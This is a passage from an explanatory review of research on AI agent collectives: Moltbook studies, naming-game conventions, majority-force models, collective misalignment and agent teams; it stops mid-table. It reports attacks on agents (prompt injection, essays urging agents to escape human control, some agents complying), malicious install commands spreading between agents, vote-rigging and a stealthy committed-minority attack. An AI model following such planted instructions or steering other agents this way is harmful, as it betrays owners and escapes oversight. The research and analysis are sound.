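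The human-looking patterns can arise without agents having friendships, tastes or reputations. Suppose two posts have one comment each, and every arriving agent picks an existing comment at random and adds its own under the same post. After the first agent comments, one post has two of the three comments, so the next agent has a two-in-three chance of choosing it. If new posts keep appearing, this process leaves most of them with a comment or two and a few with a huge number, even when all the posts are equally good. A feed that ranks posts by votes has a similar effect, because it shows popular posts to more agents.

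De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, tested a related rule on a small public wiki edited by AI agents. In their simulation, an agent created a new page 26% of the time. Otherwise it picked one of the last 100 edits at random and wrote on the same page. The simulated agents had no preference for useful or popular pages, yet 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 of them, compared with 3.1% on the real wiki. The real agents' choice of page depended mostly on how often it appeared among recent edits, and much less on how many agents had already written there.

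Copying what is popular and copying what is recent can therefore both produce a heavy tail, so we cannot tell from the tail alone which one happened, or whether the agents had better reasons for their choices. De Marzo and colleagues attribute Moltbook's patterns to agents following majorities and popular posts, which is plausible, but they did not test it directly on Moltbook. Human crowds copy one another too, so the resemblance between them and the agents is informative about how attention builds up, but it is not evidence that the agents have a human-like social life.

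Agents may also be less selective in what they copy. In a search game described in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), language-model agents copied their neighbours more than human players did. The correlation between how much an agent copied and how well it scored was only 0.25, compared with almost 0.9 for two conventional search algorithms.

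### What the agents wrote about

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, examined 122,438 posts published up to 4 February, about the first week of the site. Software grouped the titles of 106,136 English posts into 150 clusters with similar meanings. Two researchers then read samples from each cluster and sorted the clusters into six themes:

| Theme | Share of posts | Typical subjects |
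|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and identity | 31% | Whether an agent persists between sessions |
| Code and infrastructure | 22% | Login errors, schedules, ways to store memories |
| Tokens and markets | 18% | Creating and trading cryptocurrency, hiring other agents |
| Greetings and community | 16% | Announcing an agent's arrival |
| Security | 8% | Warnings about malicious files |
| Helping people | 5% | Tasks done for an owner |

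Some of the market posts advertised marketplaces where agents could hire one another for jobs ranging from collecting data to social engineering (manipulating people into giving something away). Prices were in tokens such as $CLAW and $SHELL. This looks like an early version of an economy where agents buy services from each other, but the titles don't show whether anyone did the work or got paid.

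Much of the token activity was also repetition. A separate study of the same period found the same command for creating CLAW tokens 2,411 times under 136 agent names. Two submolts devoted to creating tokens held 19% of the posts that Gautam and colleagues had archived by mid-April.

Li and colleagues interpret some posts about memory and money as signs of a drive for self-preservation. Their evidence doesn't support that, because a model trained on human writing about machines can produce such posts whenever its instructions or the conversation prompt it to. They are more cautious about consciousness, saying their findings provide no evidence of it. They also acknowledge that people may have written or directed some of the posts.

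### Whether the agents were socialising

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes the site's social life as an "illusion of sociality". The study covers 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments made by 27,269 agents over nine days from 28 January. Keyword searches found much discussion of governance, trade, mutual aid and religion. Friendly posts about humans outnumbered hostile ones by 21 to 1.

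The pattern of replies looked much less like a society. Of the comments, 88.8% responded directly to a post, and only 0.09% were replies to replies or anything deeper. About half of the comments were exact copies of other comments, and 47% of submolts became inactive within an hour of their creation. Links between agents ran in both directions in 4.1% of cases. Other studies of the site's first weeks found shares between 1% and 13%, depending on what they counted as a link. Ning Li gives 20% to 30% as typical of human social networks.

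These findings are compatible with the heavy tails, because De Marzo's team measured how attention accumulates on posts, while Zhang's team measured whether particular agents interacted repeatedly. If many agents who didn't know each other each left one comment on a popular post, attention would be concentrated on that post without any repeated interaction between particular agents.

The shallow conversations may partly result from the software. Ning Li found that 86% of first contacts between agents happened when one of them commented on a new post in the feed. An agent that wakes, comments on the latest posts and goes dormant may never check whether anyone answered. Better notifications might lead to longer exchanges even if the models stayed the same. There was somewhat more back-and-forth in later data. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13% of discussions with at least 25 comments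 consisted entirely of direct replies to the post, although a typical discussion of that size was three levels deep.

The quarter of agents that talked most about consciousness and identity had 22 partners each on average, fewer than the 35 in the next quarter but more than the 18 in the quarter that talked about them least. These published figures contradict Zhang's claim that the agents that talk most about these subjects interact least.

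### How much the agents did on their own

Ning Li used the timing of posts to try to separate human influence from the agents' own activity. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person can prompt it at any moment. Li measured how even the intervals were with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a coefficient of 0.18, while gaps of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 14 hours, which have the same average, give 1.44.

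The data cover 226,938 posts over 14 days. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which the study treats as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which it treats as human-influenced.

The study also traced the first appearance of six viral themes. The earliest posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from agents with irregular timing. The first post hostile to humanity came from an agent in the middle range, and such posts became seven times rarer after a shutdown in early February. The phrase "my human" matched suggestions in Moltbook's SKILL.md file, and the origin of talk about secret languages was unclear. None of these four agents was clearly regular, but so few agents were regular that a random pick of four would include none of them about half of the time.

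Timing is also an imperfect sign of human involvement. If an agent posts exactly every four hours but goes offline once for 44 hours, any 20 consecutive gaps between posts that include the outage give a score of 1.45, well inside the "human-influenced" range. Conversely, a person can write advertisements and have a program post them on a perfect schedule.

The study's main check uses the shutdown, which lasted about 44 hours. Owners then had to log their agents in again. Irregular posters made up 88% of the agents active in the first six hours afterward, which the study attributes to people returning by hand. But it also reports that regular posters were unusually common over the next few days because, it says, they needed no manual reconnection. These explanations cannot both be right, so the 54.8% is better read as the share of agents with irregular timing than as the share under human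 direction.

The evidence of manipulation is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in part of Li's data, posting nearly all of those comments on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests that the same operator controlled them. Zhang's team found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts, in 13.7% of agents.

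The timing of posts gives mixed evidence of human involvement. In the first nine days, activity peaked during North American and European working hours. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people were running their agents interactively. Over 78 days, however, Gautam and colleagues found posts spread almost evenly around the clock. Perhaps owners experimented by hand at first and later left their agents running. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, but could not confirm that every account was an AI.

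Owners can also shape their agents' posts by changing the agents' set-up, without prompting any individual post. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. About 94% of the surveyed owners had changed their agent's set-up, and about two-thirds did so at least weekly. One owner had told his agent to focus on affordable food, then added finance when he noticed it was "always responding to the same stuff". The survey covered only owners of agents whose posts stood out, and fewer than one in five of the people contacted gave a usable answer, so typical owners may be less involved.

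Without new material, the agents tended to repeat themselves. Lai and colleagues measured how much the meaning of each user's or agent's posts varied within a week, on a scale where two unrelated Reddit posts would score 100%. Reddit users averaged 88% and Moltbook agents 55%, and the agents' posts became even less varied over their first month.

Classing a post as either human or autonomous is therefore often too simple. The owner in the food example wrote none of the later posts about finance, but they would not have existed without him. His responsibility for them differs from that of someone who typed a manifesto and posted it under an agent's name.

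### What an agent can do after reading a post

Suppose the student from the earlier examples lets her agent read Moltbook. One post recommends a free add-on that finds cheaper bicycles and gives a command to install it. If she showed the post to a chatbot, it could repeat the advice, but she would have to run the command herself, whereas her agent can run it immediately. If the add-on is malicious, it can copy her saved passwords before she knows the post exists. The agent can also save the recommendation in its memory files and publish it in its own post, where other agents will read it.

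Whether such an instruction spreads depends on how many agents read each copy and what share of them repost it. If 300 agents read each copy and one in 200 reposts it, each copy produces 1.5 new ones and the instruction spreads. If only one in 400 reposts it, each copy produces 0.75 and the instruction dies out. A site can reduce the number of readers by changing what it shows, and developers can reduce the share who repost by making agents more cautious.

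De Marzo and colleagues warn that false information could persist on Moltbook no matter how weakly it spreads, because a few hubs reach many agents. That conclusion comes from a mathematical result about idealised networks. Their study measured attention to posts rather than the spread of false claims, and most posts on Moltbook stop getting attention within hours.

There is some evidence that text on the site shapes what agents write. Before the shutdown, 17.2% of content used the "my human" language suggested in Moltbook's own file. Harmful instructions could spread the same way, though less easily, because models refuse some requests.

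*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents and found that 18.4% of the posts contained language that could prompt an action. The method looked for words such as "run", "use", "should" and "how to", so it would also count a friendly tip. Posts with this language drew a higher share of replies warning against unsafe behaviour than other posts, and insults were rare. Manik and Wang see this as an early form of social regulation without a moderator. The warnings could also come from each model's safety training rather than from a norm the agents share. The study had no data on what agents did on their owners' computers, so it cannot show whether the warnings stopped any of them from following an instruction.

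Zhang's team looked at attacks and found a weaker defence. Only 7.5% of responses warned about the attack or reported it, while 4.9% went along with it and 17% discussed it as an interesting idea. Prompt injection, also seen in the simulated markets, made up only 3.7% of the attacks. Nearly a third were social engineering, often essays urging agents to free themselves from human control.

Post scores on Moltbook are better evidence of vote-rigging than of what agents preferred. Zhang and colleagues found that attack posts averaged 309 points, six times the average of 51 for normal posts, and they take this as a sign that the site's ranking rewards attacks. But four posts, with almost 2.8 million points between them, account for much of the gap. Without them, attack posts would have averaged at most 136 points. Three of the four came from accounts in the group that had flooded the site with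 comments. The top post had about 27 times as many points as there were agents in the data, and another post contained working code for cheating the voting system.

Zhang's team also found that 101 agents had posted 572 strings that looked like access keys for online services. Some may have been fakes or examples, but a working key would let a stranger use the owner's account.

Moltbook itself had a more serious flaw. Wiz discovered that the site had left its database unprotected, and the news site 404 Media found that this let people post as any agent, which led to the shutdown. An attacker could have posted instructions under the name of an agent that others already followed. The owners of the agents reading those posts could not have prevented this by securing their own computers, though strictly limiting what their agents could do would have reduced the damage.

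## How groups of agents come to agree

On Moltbook, researchers often could not tell whether agents were influencing one another or being steered by their owners. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the agents in them have no owners. Researchers put copies of a language model in a group, give them a choice between equally good options, and record whether they settle on the same one. If they do, they have formed a convention, a choice that each member keeps because the others do, like driving on the left.

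### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used a game that researchers had already tried with people. In the standard version, 24 agents run on the same model and meet in pairs:

1. Software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent gets a list of ten letters in random order and picks one without seeing the other's choice.
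3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. The software adds the result to each agent's memory, which holds its last five meetings.

The instructions tell each agent to maximise its own points in a two-player game. They don't mention a group, so nothing rewards the agents for agreeing as a population.

The agents still reached agreement. Most early meetings failed, then several letters were popular at once, and finally the group settled on one. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B shared a convention by round 15, while those running on the older Llama 2 70B took longer. If a round means as many meetings as there are agents, as in the team's later work, each agent had taken part in about 30 meetings by then. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement in a similar number of rounds.

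Most of this happens because agents tend to repeat a letter after a match and switch after a failure. In a version with only two letters, agents repeated their letter 99% of the time after matching their partner and switched 97% of the time after failing to match. A slightly more common letter produces more matches, so more agents repeat it and it becomes even more common.

### How a group acquires a bias its members do not show

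Groups of agents can consistently agree on one option even when agents choosing alone show no clear preference for it. In games where the group had to agree on a letter, any letter would have worked equally well. When the list included the whole alphabet, groups always chose A, as expected, because single agents overwhelmingly picked A too. For a game with only Q and M, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 agents with no memory to choose 10,000 times. They picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with having no preference, yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M.

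The bias came from how the agents responded to their early meetings. After failing to match twice in a row, agents that had opened with M and switched to Q went back to M 85% of the time, while agents that had opened with Q and switched to M went back to Q only 45% of the time. An agent that has not yet met anyone cannot show either habit. By the third meeting, agents picked M about 56% of the time, and the feedback between matching and repeating then amplified this lead.

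Llama 3 groups also chose M in all 40 runs, and Llama 2 groups did so in 36. The result is weaker for Claude, whose groups chose M in 26 runs and Q in 14. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

A sequel from largely the same team, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), used words with social meaning instead of letters. It tested 11 pairs of words on four models. Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one, and sometimes reversed one. Single Llama agents, for instance, preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". Agents on all four models started with nearly identical preferences for "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups chose "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups chose "his".

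Larger groups were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" was 60% with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically 100% with 1,000. Early luck can lead a small group to agree on either word, but it averages out in a large group, so a slight bias in the agents' habits decides the outcome. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 51% of the time, heads will win a contest of 11 tosses about 53% of the time, but a contest of 10,000 tosses about 98% of the time. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

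### How a committed minority overturns a convention

Once every agent's memory contains only successful meetings with one letter, the group keeps using it. To see how firmly, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other letter, whatever happened. They then looked for the smallest number that would convert everyone else:

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
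|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Groups tended to settle on the letter M by themselves, and M was also harder to dislodge, except with Claude. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q abandoned it without any outside pressure. A well-known experiment with people put the threshold at about 25%, but the models' results vary too much to support a general figure for agents. The rows are also not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents had a memory of only three meetings and the researchers ran each of those tests just three times.

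An attacker who controls a few agents in a group could use the same method. They may only need to repeat one choice until the rest adopt it, and none of the individual messages would look like an attack, because the attacker would not have to break into the other agents or send them malicious instructions.

### Whether the models already knew the ending

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the agents in these experiments may be reproducing a known result rather than organising themselves. Papers on the naming game are in the models' training data, and a model shown the instructions can identify a coordination game and predict that it will end in agreement.

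The original team answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). When the team asked models whether they faced one player or a whole population, every answer was one player. The models also answered that the best move after a match was to keep playing the same letter. If agents had rigidly followed that advice, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. A few stubborn agents also could not have converted a group that was only replaying an outcome remembered from training. This is a good defence of the group-level findings, but it leaves open how far the habit of repeating whatever worked came from training. The team accepts that agents may well have learned it there.

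An independent test, Bin Tareaf's *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), found a different shortcut. Twelve smaller open models played a naming game in which every agent at first saw the same ten names in the same order, and conventions formed mostly because the agents shared a preference among the names as listed. When each agent got its own random order, groups running on seven of eight models still agreed but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and groups on the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Flint Ashery and colleagues had randomised the order from the start, so this shortcut cannot explain their results. Of all the social behaviours Bin Tareaf tested, in 9,115 runs, only the formation of conventions was robust to changes in the set-up.

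### Agreement without any reward

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents get no reward for agreeing, unlike agents in the naming game, who earn points for matching. Half of the agents in a group start with one meaningless option, such as the letter k, and half with another, such as z. The software picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents and their current letters, and asks which letter it wants to support. The agent has no memory and doesn't see its own earlier choice. The software repeats this until each agent has chosen about ten times.

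With 50 agents, groups running on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while groups running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

A single formula describes how nearly all the models chose. Let m be the size of the majority, which is the number of agents holding option A minus the number holding B, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1, when everyone holds B, through 0 for an even split, to 1 when everyone holds A. The probability that the next agent picks A is

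P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

The function tanh converts any number into one between −1 and 1, so P stays between 0 and 1. The parameter β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. An agent chooses either option with equal probability when β is 0 and almost always joins the larger side when β is very large.

Here is what the formula gives for a weak and a strong majority force:

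| Share of the group holding A | m | Chance of picking A, β = 0.5 | Chance of picking A, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 55% | 77% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 65% | 97% |
| 100% | 1 | 73% | 99.8% |

Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold A. With the weak force, the next agent picks A 55% of the time, below its current share of 60%, so the majority tends to shrink towards an even split. With the strong force, the agent picks A 77% of the time, so the majority grows, and the pull gets stronger as it does. Small majorities die out when β is below 1 and grow when it is above 1.

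Physicists already knew this formula from the study of magnets. Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a tiny magnet. The atoms tend to align with one another, but heat disrupts the alignment. When the iron is hot, their directions cancel out, but below a certain temperature most of them line up and the whole piece becomes magnetic. In the simplest model of this process, the Curie-Weiss model, each atom points up or down and responds to the average direction of all the others, just as each agent sees everyone's choice. The majority force corresponds to the inverse of temperature, so a weak force is equivalent to hot iron. The likeness is purely mathematical, but it allowed De Marzo and colleagues to use known results about magnets to predict whether a group would agree and how long it would take.

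De Marzo told the news site ScienceAlert that every model the team tested follows this law, as Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. The one exception in the preprint is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fitted the formula poorly and leaned slightly against small majorities.

### Why the largest group that can agree depends on the model

A majority force β above 1 produces a majority, but not necessarily unanimity. At β = 1.5, for example, a group settles with about 93% of its agents on one side, because agents leave the majority as fast as others rejoin it.

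We can estimate roughly when everyone will agree. In a group that is already unanimous, the chance that the next agent dissents is about e^(−2β), which is 0.25% at β = 3. At that rate, a group of 50 would average 0.12 dissenters and usually be unanimous, while a group of 1,000 would have two or three dissenters at almost any moment. Full agreement is likely only if the expected number of dissenters is below about one, so β must be at least half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold with a more careful calculation. Above it, even large groups agree quickly, but below it the time needed grows exponentially with the group's size, so in practice large groups never fully agree.

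Larger groups have a second disadvantage, because for most models the majority force weakens as the list of other agents gets longer. A group can agree only up to the size at which this force falls to the threshold, which rises with group size. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. When 150 Llama 3 agents could not agree and the researchers split them up by their choices, the subgroups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree.

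The limit rose steeply with a model's score on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the more common letter in a nearly balanced list of 501 letters 80% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo did so 75% of the time, so an inability to count doesn't explain the weaker models' lower limits. The two models differed in how far they followed the majority when the list showed other agents' choices. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well have higher limits.

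De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 300 stable relationships. The comparison favors the agents because each one received a complete, up-to-date list of everyone's choices, while Dunbar's number concerns people who have to know one another. Thousands of people might also reach agreement if they could all see a live tally.

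### Groups that settle against their members' leaning

The experiment used meaningless letters because, when the options were "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the formula no longer fitted. The options in real decisions are rarely neutral either. A follow-up paper, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), therefore accounts for the agents' own leaning by replacing m in the formula with m + h, where h is positive if the agents lean towards A and negative if they lean towards B.

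The two forces can pull in opposite directions. Suppose β is 2 and the agents lean mildly towards A, with h = 0.2. In an evenly split group, an agent picks A 69% of the time. But if 90% of the group already holds B, the same agent picks A only 8% of the time. That is less than A's 10% share, so B remains the majority choice even though every agent leans towards A. With a stronger leaning of h = 0.5, the agent would still pick A 23% of the time, and A would recover.

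The follow-up tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as globalism and nationalism or cats and dogs. By its measurements, groups could get stuck on the opinion they leaned against in more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. The Gemini model and GPT-5 mini ran with minimal reasoning, and more reasoning might change the result. Groups with a strong leaning did not get stuck this way. For example, Gemma agents always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, even when the group started heavily in favour of fossil fuels.

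The paper calls the stuck groups "misaligned", meaning only that they hold the opposite of what they would have chosen from an even start. Neither outcome is a safety problem when the choice is between cats and dogs. The worry is that a group could also get stuck opposing a leaning that developers gave the agents deliberately, such as a reluctance to help with fraud. The experiments didn't test this, because agents only named an opinion and didn't have to act on it.

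Stubborn agents could also push a group into the stuck state, and the group stayed there after they left. On one pair, 35 stubborn agents, 41% of all agents present, permanently converted 50 ordinary Gemma agents. For some other pairs, De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough. An agent responds to the choices it sees, so a few agents that post constantly, or one person with many accounts, could have the effect of a much larger group.

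### What a test of one agent leaves out

Developers mostly test models one at a time, and a model can pass every individual test yet still produce a group result that nobody checked for. A developer testing Llama 3.1 agents individually would find an even split between Q and M, but couldn't tell from this that a group of 24 copies would choose M every time. Checking a single Gemma agent's opinion would likewise reveal little about a group in which most agents already held the opposite opinion.

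The studies also suggest that although testing an agent in isolation is misleading, testing it in the situations a group would create can predict the group's behaviour well. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to pick each word in all 1,365 possible states of its memory. Simulations built from these records closely matched groups of live agents. De Marzo and colleagues measured β and h from individual choices and then correctly predicted which groups would get stuck.

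There can be too many such situations to test each one. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five meetings can face 1,365 of them, and with ten words it could face more than ten billion. Agents that exchange ordinary text can face an unlimited number, so developers would have to test a sample or run trial groups. The trial groups would have to be about as large as the real ones, because an outcome that is uncertain among 10 agents can be inevitable among 1,000.

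### Mixed models and questions with right answers

Each of these groups consisted of copies of one model, but agents from different owners will often run on different models. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) had mixed groups play a version of the naming game. Each group had 24 agents, eight each on a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Agents on the same model shared a meaningless label, which filled their memories at the start. In all seven families tested, the group settled most often on the label of the largest or most capable model. In contests between two models, the stronger model's label won 81% of the time for Claude, 83% for Qwen 3.5 and 67% for both GPT-5 and Gemma 4.

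No label was better than another, so accuracy does not explain the stronger models' influence. Minegishi and colleagues trace it to the same tendency that De Marzo measured. A stronger model more consistently repeats the most common label in its memory, which at the start is its own. Weaker models switch sooner to the labels they hear. If this carries over to real systems, a company that adds one powerful model to a team of cheap ones may give the whole team that model's biases. When the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, which is too close to a third each to show that any one model led.

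Mixing different models can also slow agreement. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), mixed groups discussing a neutral topic converged more slowly and less evenly than groups made up of copies of the same model.

The evidence so far suggests that a group of agents can drift even when a question has a right answer, as many real questions do. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that De Marzo's group repeated a 1950s experiment in which people had to say which line matched another in length. Models that were always right when alone began to give wrong answers after reading that other participants had chosen the wrong line. They did so more often when the prompt described the others as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots.

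More capable models can make a group more accurate if enough of its agents use them. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested groups of seven agents with different mixes of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and the groups with a GPT-4o majority were consistently more accurate. But the groups made more high-confidence errors when agents saw more of their neighbours' answers and relied less on their own.

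Outside facts can also divide a group rather than unite it. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes the Flag Game, in which each agent sees a small piece of a hidden flag and the group has to work out the country. In one run, a group of 16 agents agreed on the right country, while a group of 64 split between two. The larger group had more evidence, but also more agents to support a mistaken reading of it. This is a single run, so it doesn't show how often large groups fail this way.

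None of these experiments gave the agents anything real to lose. De Marzo told Dolan that goals or rewards should make agreement easier. That may be true when all the agents gain from the same choice, as in the naming game. It is less likely when they work for principals who want different things, like the buyers and sellers in the simulated markets. Nobody has yet measured the majority force in such a group.

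## Agents that organise themselves without being told to

The agents in the naming game only had to choose the same word. A group with real work to do also has to decide who does what, and its members can duplicate a lot of work before they settle that. In August 2026, Pal, Wang and Buehler of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) introduced SwarmWorld, a simulation that leaves agents to divide the work themselves. They compared the results with those of agents working alone.

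### A shared world compared with isolated agents

*SwarmWorld* (2026), a summary of the project by the technology institute Envisioning, describes hundreds of initially identical agents in a simulated landscape, each observing only its own surroundings. The agents can build devices from a fixed set of materials and actions, and write the small programs that control them. The researchers then remove the agents and expose the devices to disturbances that the agents never encountered. A simulator with fixed rules determines whether a device keeps working, so a group can't score well by describing its inventions persuasively.

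In the comparison runs, agents searched separately and the researchers took the best of the results. Agents that shared a world produced a wider range of devices, and their collection held up better under disturbance, but isolated agents were still competitive at producing the single strongest device. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning and technology, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the experiments support "a bounded form of swarm advantage". Interaction is most valuable when the result depends on building and maintaining a whole body of technology.

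Copying can limit a group's chance of finding a record-breaking design because it reduces the number of independent attempts. If each of 100 isolated agents has a 1% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the agents share a world and copy one another so much that their attempts are equivalent to only 20 independent ones, the chance falls to about 18%. Copying does less harm when the goal is to maintain a working collection of designs. For example, an agent that can examine a neighbour's broken pump can repair it or build a better one, while an isolated agent has to start from nothing.

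Nobody assigned roles to the agents in SwarmWorld, but some became explorers and others builders, caretakers or coordinators, and they changed roles as the collection matured. They mostly adopted an existing technology after observing a device, rather than after hearing about it from another agent. They could read and rerun the device's control program, so they got a working part rather than a description. Biologists use the term stigmergy for this kind of coordination, in which individuals respond to traces that others leave in their surroundings, as termites do when they build nests.

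Agents had already taken on unassigned roles in *Project Sid* (2024), where groups of 30 sorted themselves into distinct and mostly lasting roles within 20 minutes. Language models learn from text that often describes villages with farmers and guards, so the roles may come more from that text than from the needs of the group. SwarmWorld is a better test because it also measures whether the agents' devices worked.

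Sharing can help even in the search for one best object, if agents can improve on each other's attempts. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), agents looked for ways to strengthen an unusual electronic state of matter. The connected group reached each target score hours before the isolated agents, some of which never reached it. In one trial, the isolated agents needed 21 hours and 52 small improvements to raise their best score from 1.26 to 3.20. The probability example above assumes that a record comes from one lucky guess, so it fits badly when each good result is a starting point for the next.

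However, a shared record is useful only if agents go back to it. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how agents in the AI Village, a long-running public experiment, wrote onboarding guides but didn't direct newcomers to them. They also wrote up lessons and later learned them again.

### Coordinating without knowing that others exist

The agents in SwarmWorld lived in a world designed for sharing. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested whether agents would use each other's work when nothing in their instructions mentioned other agents. Four agents each received a short arithmetic problem and a storage area that the instructions presented as the agent's own. Two of the problems were halves of one calculation. In one run, the pair proceeded like this:

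1. One agent had to add up the digits of 861298, a sum called C_B, and multiply it by C_A, which it did not have.
2. The other had to add up the digits of 659838 to get C_A, and multiply it by C_B, which it did not have.
3. Both found the storage empty and saved what they could calculate, C_B = 34 and C_A = 39.
4. Both looked again, found a second entry and read it.
5. Both submitted 34 × 39 = 1,326, the correct answer.

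A second researcher rebuilt the experiment using only a written description. When the agents shared storage, both got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. When each agent had identical but private storage, the two agents never both got the right answer.

OpenAI's gpt-6-astra agents read each other's entries in all 50 runs when their instructions included the ordinary sentence "check your workspace again before submitting", but in only 1 of 50 runs when it was left out. Without that sentence, they looked at the storage once, before anyone had written anything, and never returned. Other models failed at an earlier step because they didn't save their half.

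None of this shows that the agents meant to communicate. The entries carried no author's name, so an agent could have mistaken its partner's number for one it had stored itself. The problems also supplied the labels C_A and C_B, so the agents did not have to form their own naming convention. But a company that lets several agents share a storage area has connected them, whether or not it meant to. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend giving each agent a separate space and logging which agent reads what.

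### Rewarding a whole group

Developers can also train a model to work in groups. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) did this in *Avalon-M1* with a 120-billion-parameter model at the company General Reasoning. One copy of the model acts as chief executive. It reads the task, hires up to eight specialists, which are also copies of the model, and gives each a role. The copies share files and a message board, and they work against a time limit, so it helps to divide the work.

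Under an individual reward, training strengthens whatever earned an agent its own points. Under a collective reward, every agent's training depends on the total for the group:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Here rₖ is what agent k earned and n is the number of agents. Suppose three agents build a program. One earns 6 points for code that passes its tests, another earns 2 for a repair, and the third earns nothing because it only checked the others' work. Individual rewards would give the checker no reason to check. With a collective reward, all three share the total of 8. Training compares this total with the average for other attempts at the same task. If that average is 5, training makes everything the three agents wrote in this attempt more likely.

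Zarov and colleagues' method gives an idle agent as much credit as the one that did the work, so training needs many attempts to separate useful behaviour from luck. They are unsure whether the method would work for groups of hundreds of agents.

*s³* (2026) compares collective and individual rewards in a task where each agent holds a number that the others need. With a collective reward, about 80% of groups ended up with every agent announcing its number once, and agents learned to send before they read. With individual rewards, more and more agents read their teammates' numbers first, and many eventually stopped sending their own.

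Individual rewards can still support teamwork if agents earn them by helping. In the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, agents bid in auctions for the right to take the next step of a task. Agents whose actions help to complete the task earn virtual money and get more chances to act, while unhelpful ones lose money and may drop out. These agents specialised too. Sharing in the number task probably suffered because agents gained nothing by sending their numbers, not because each had its own score.

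Avalon-M1's groups of agents changed their structure during training. In software-building tasks, the share of hires given the title of lead rose from about 1% to 11%. The lead wrote much of the program itself, and its teammates read its work record 15 times as often as one another's. The share of groups in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. The groups organised themselves only within limits, because the software imposed a chief executive and training penalised groups that hired fewer specialists than they were allowed.

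### What larger groups gained

With up to eight specialists, Avalon-M1 beat a single copy of itself on 12 of 16 tests, by an average of 3.6 percentage points across all of them. The best size depended on the work:

| Test | One agent | Up to 2 specialists | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
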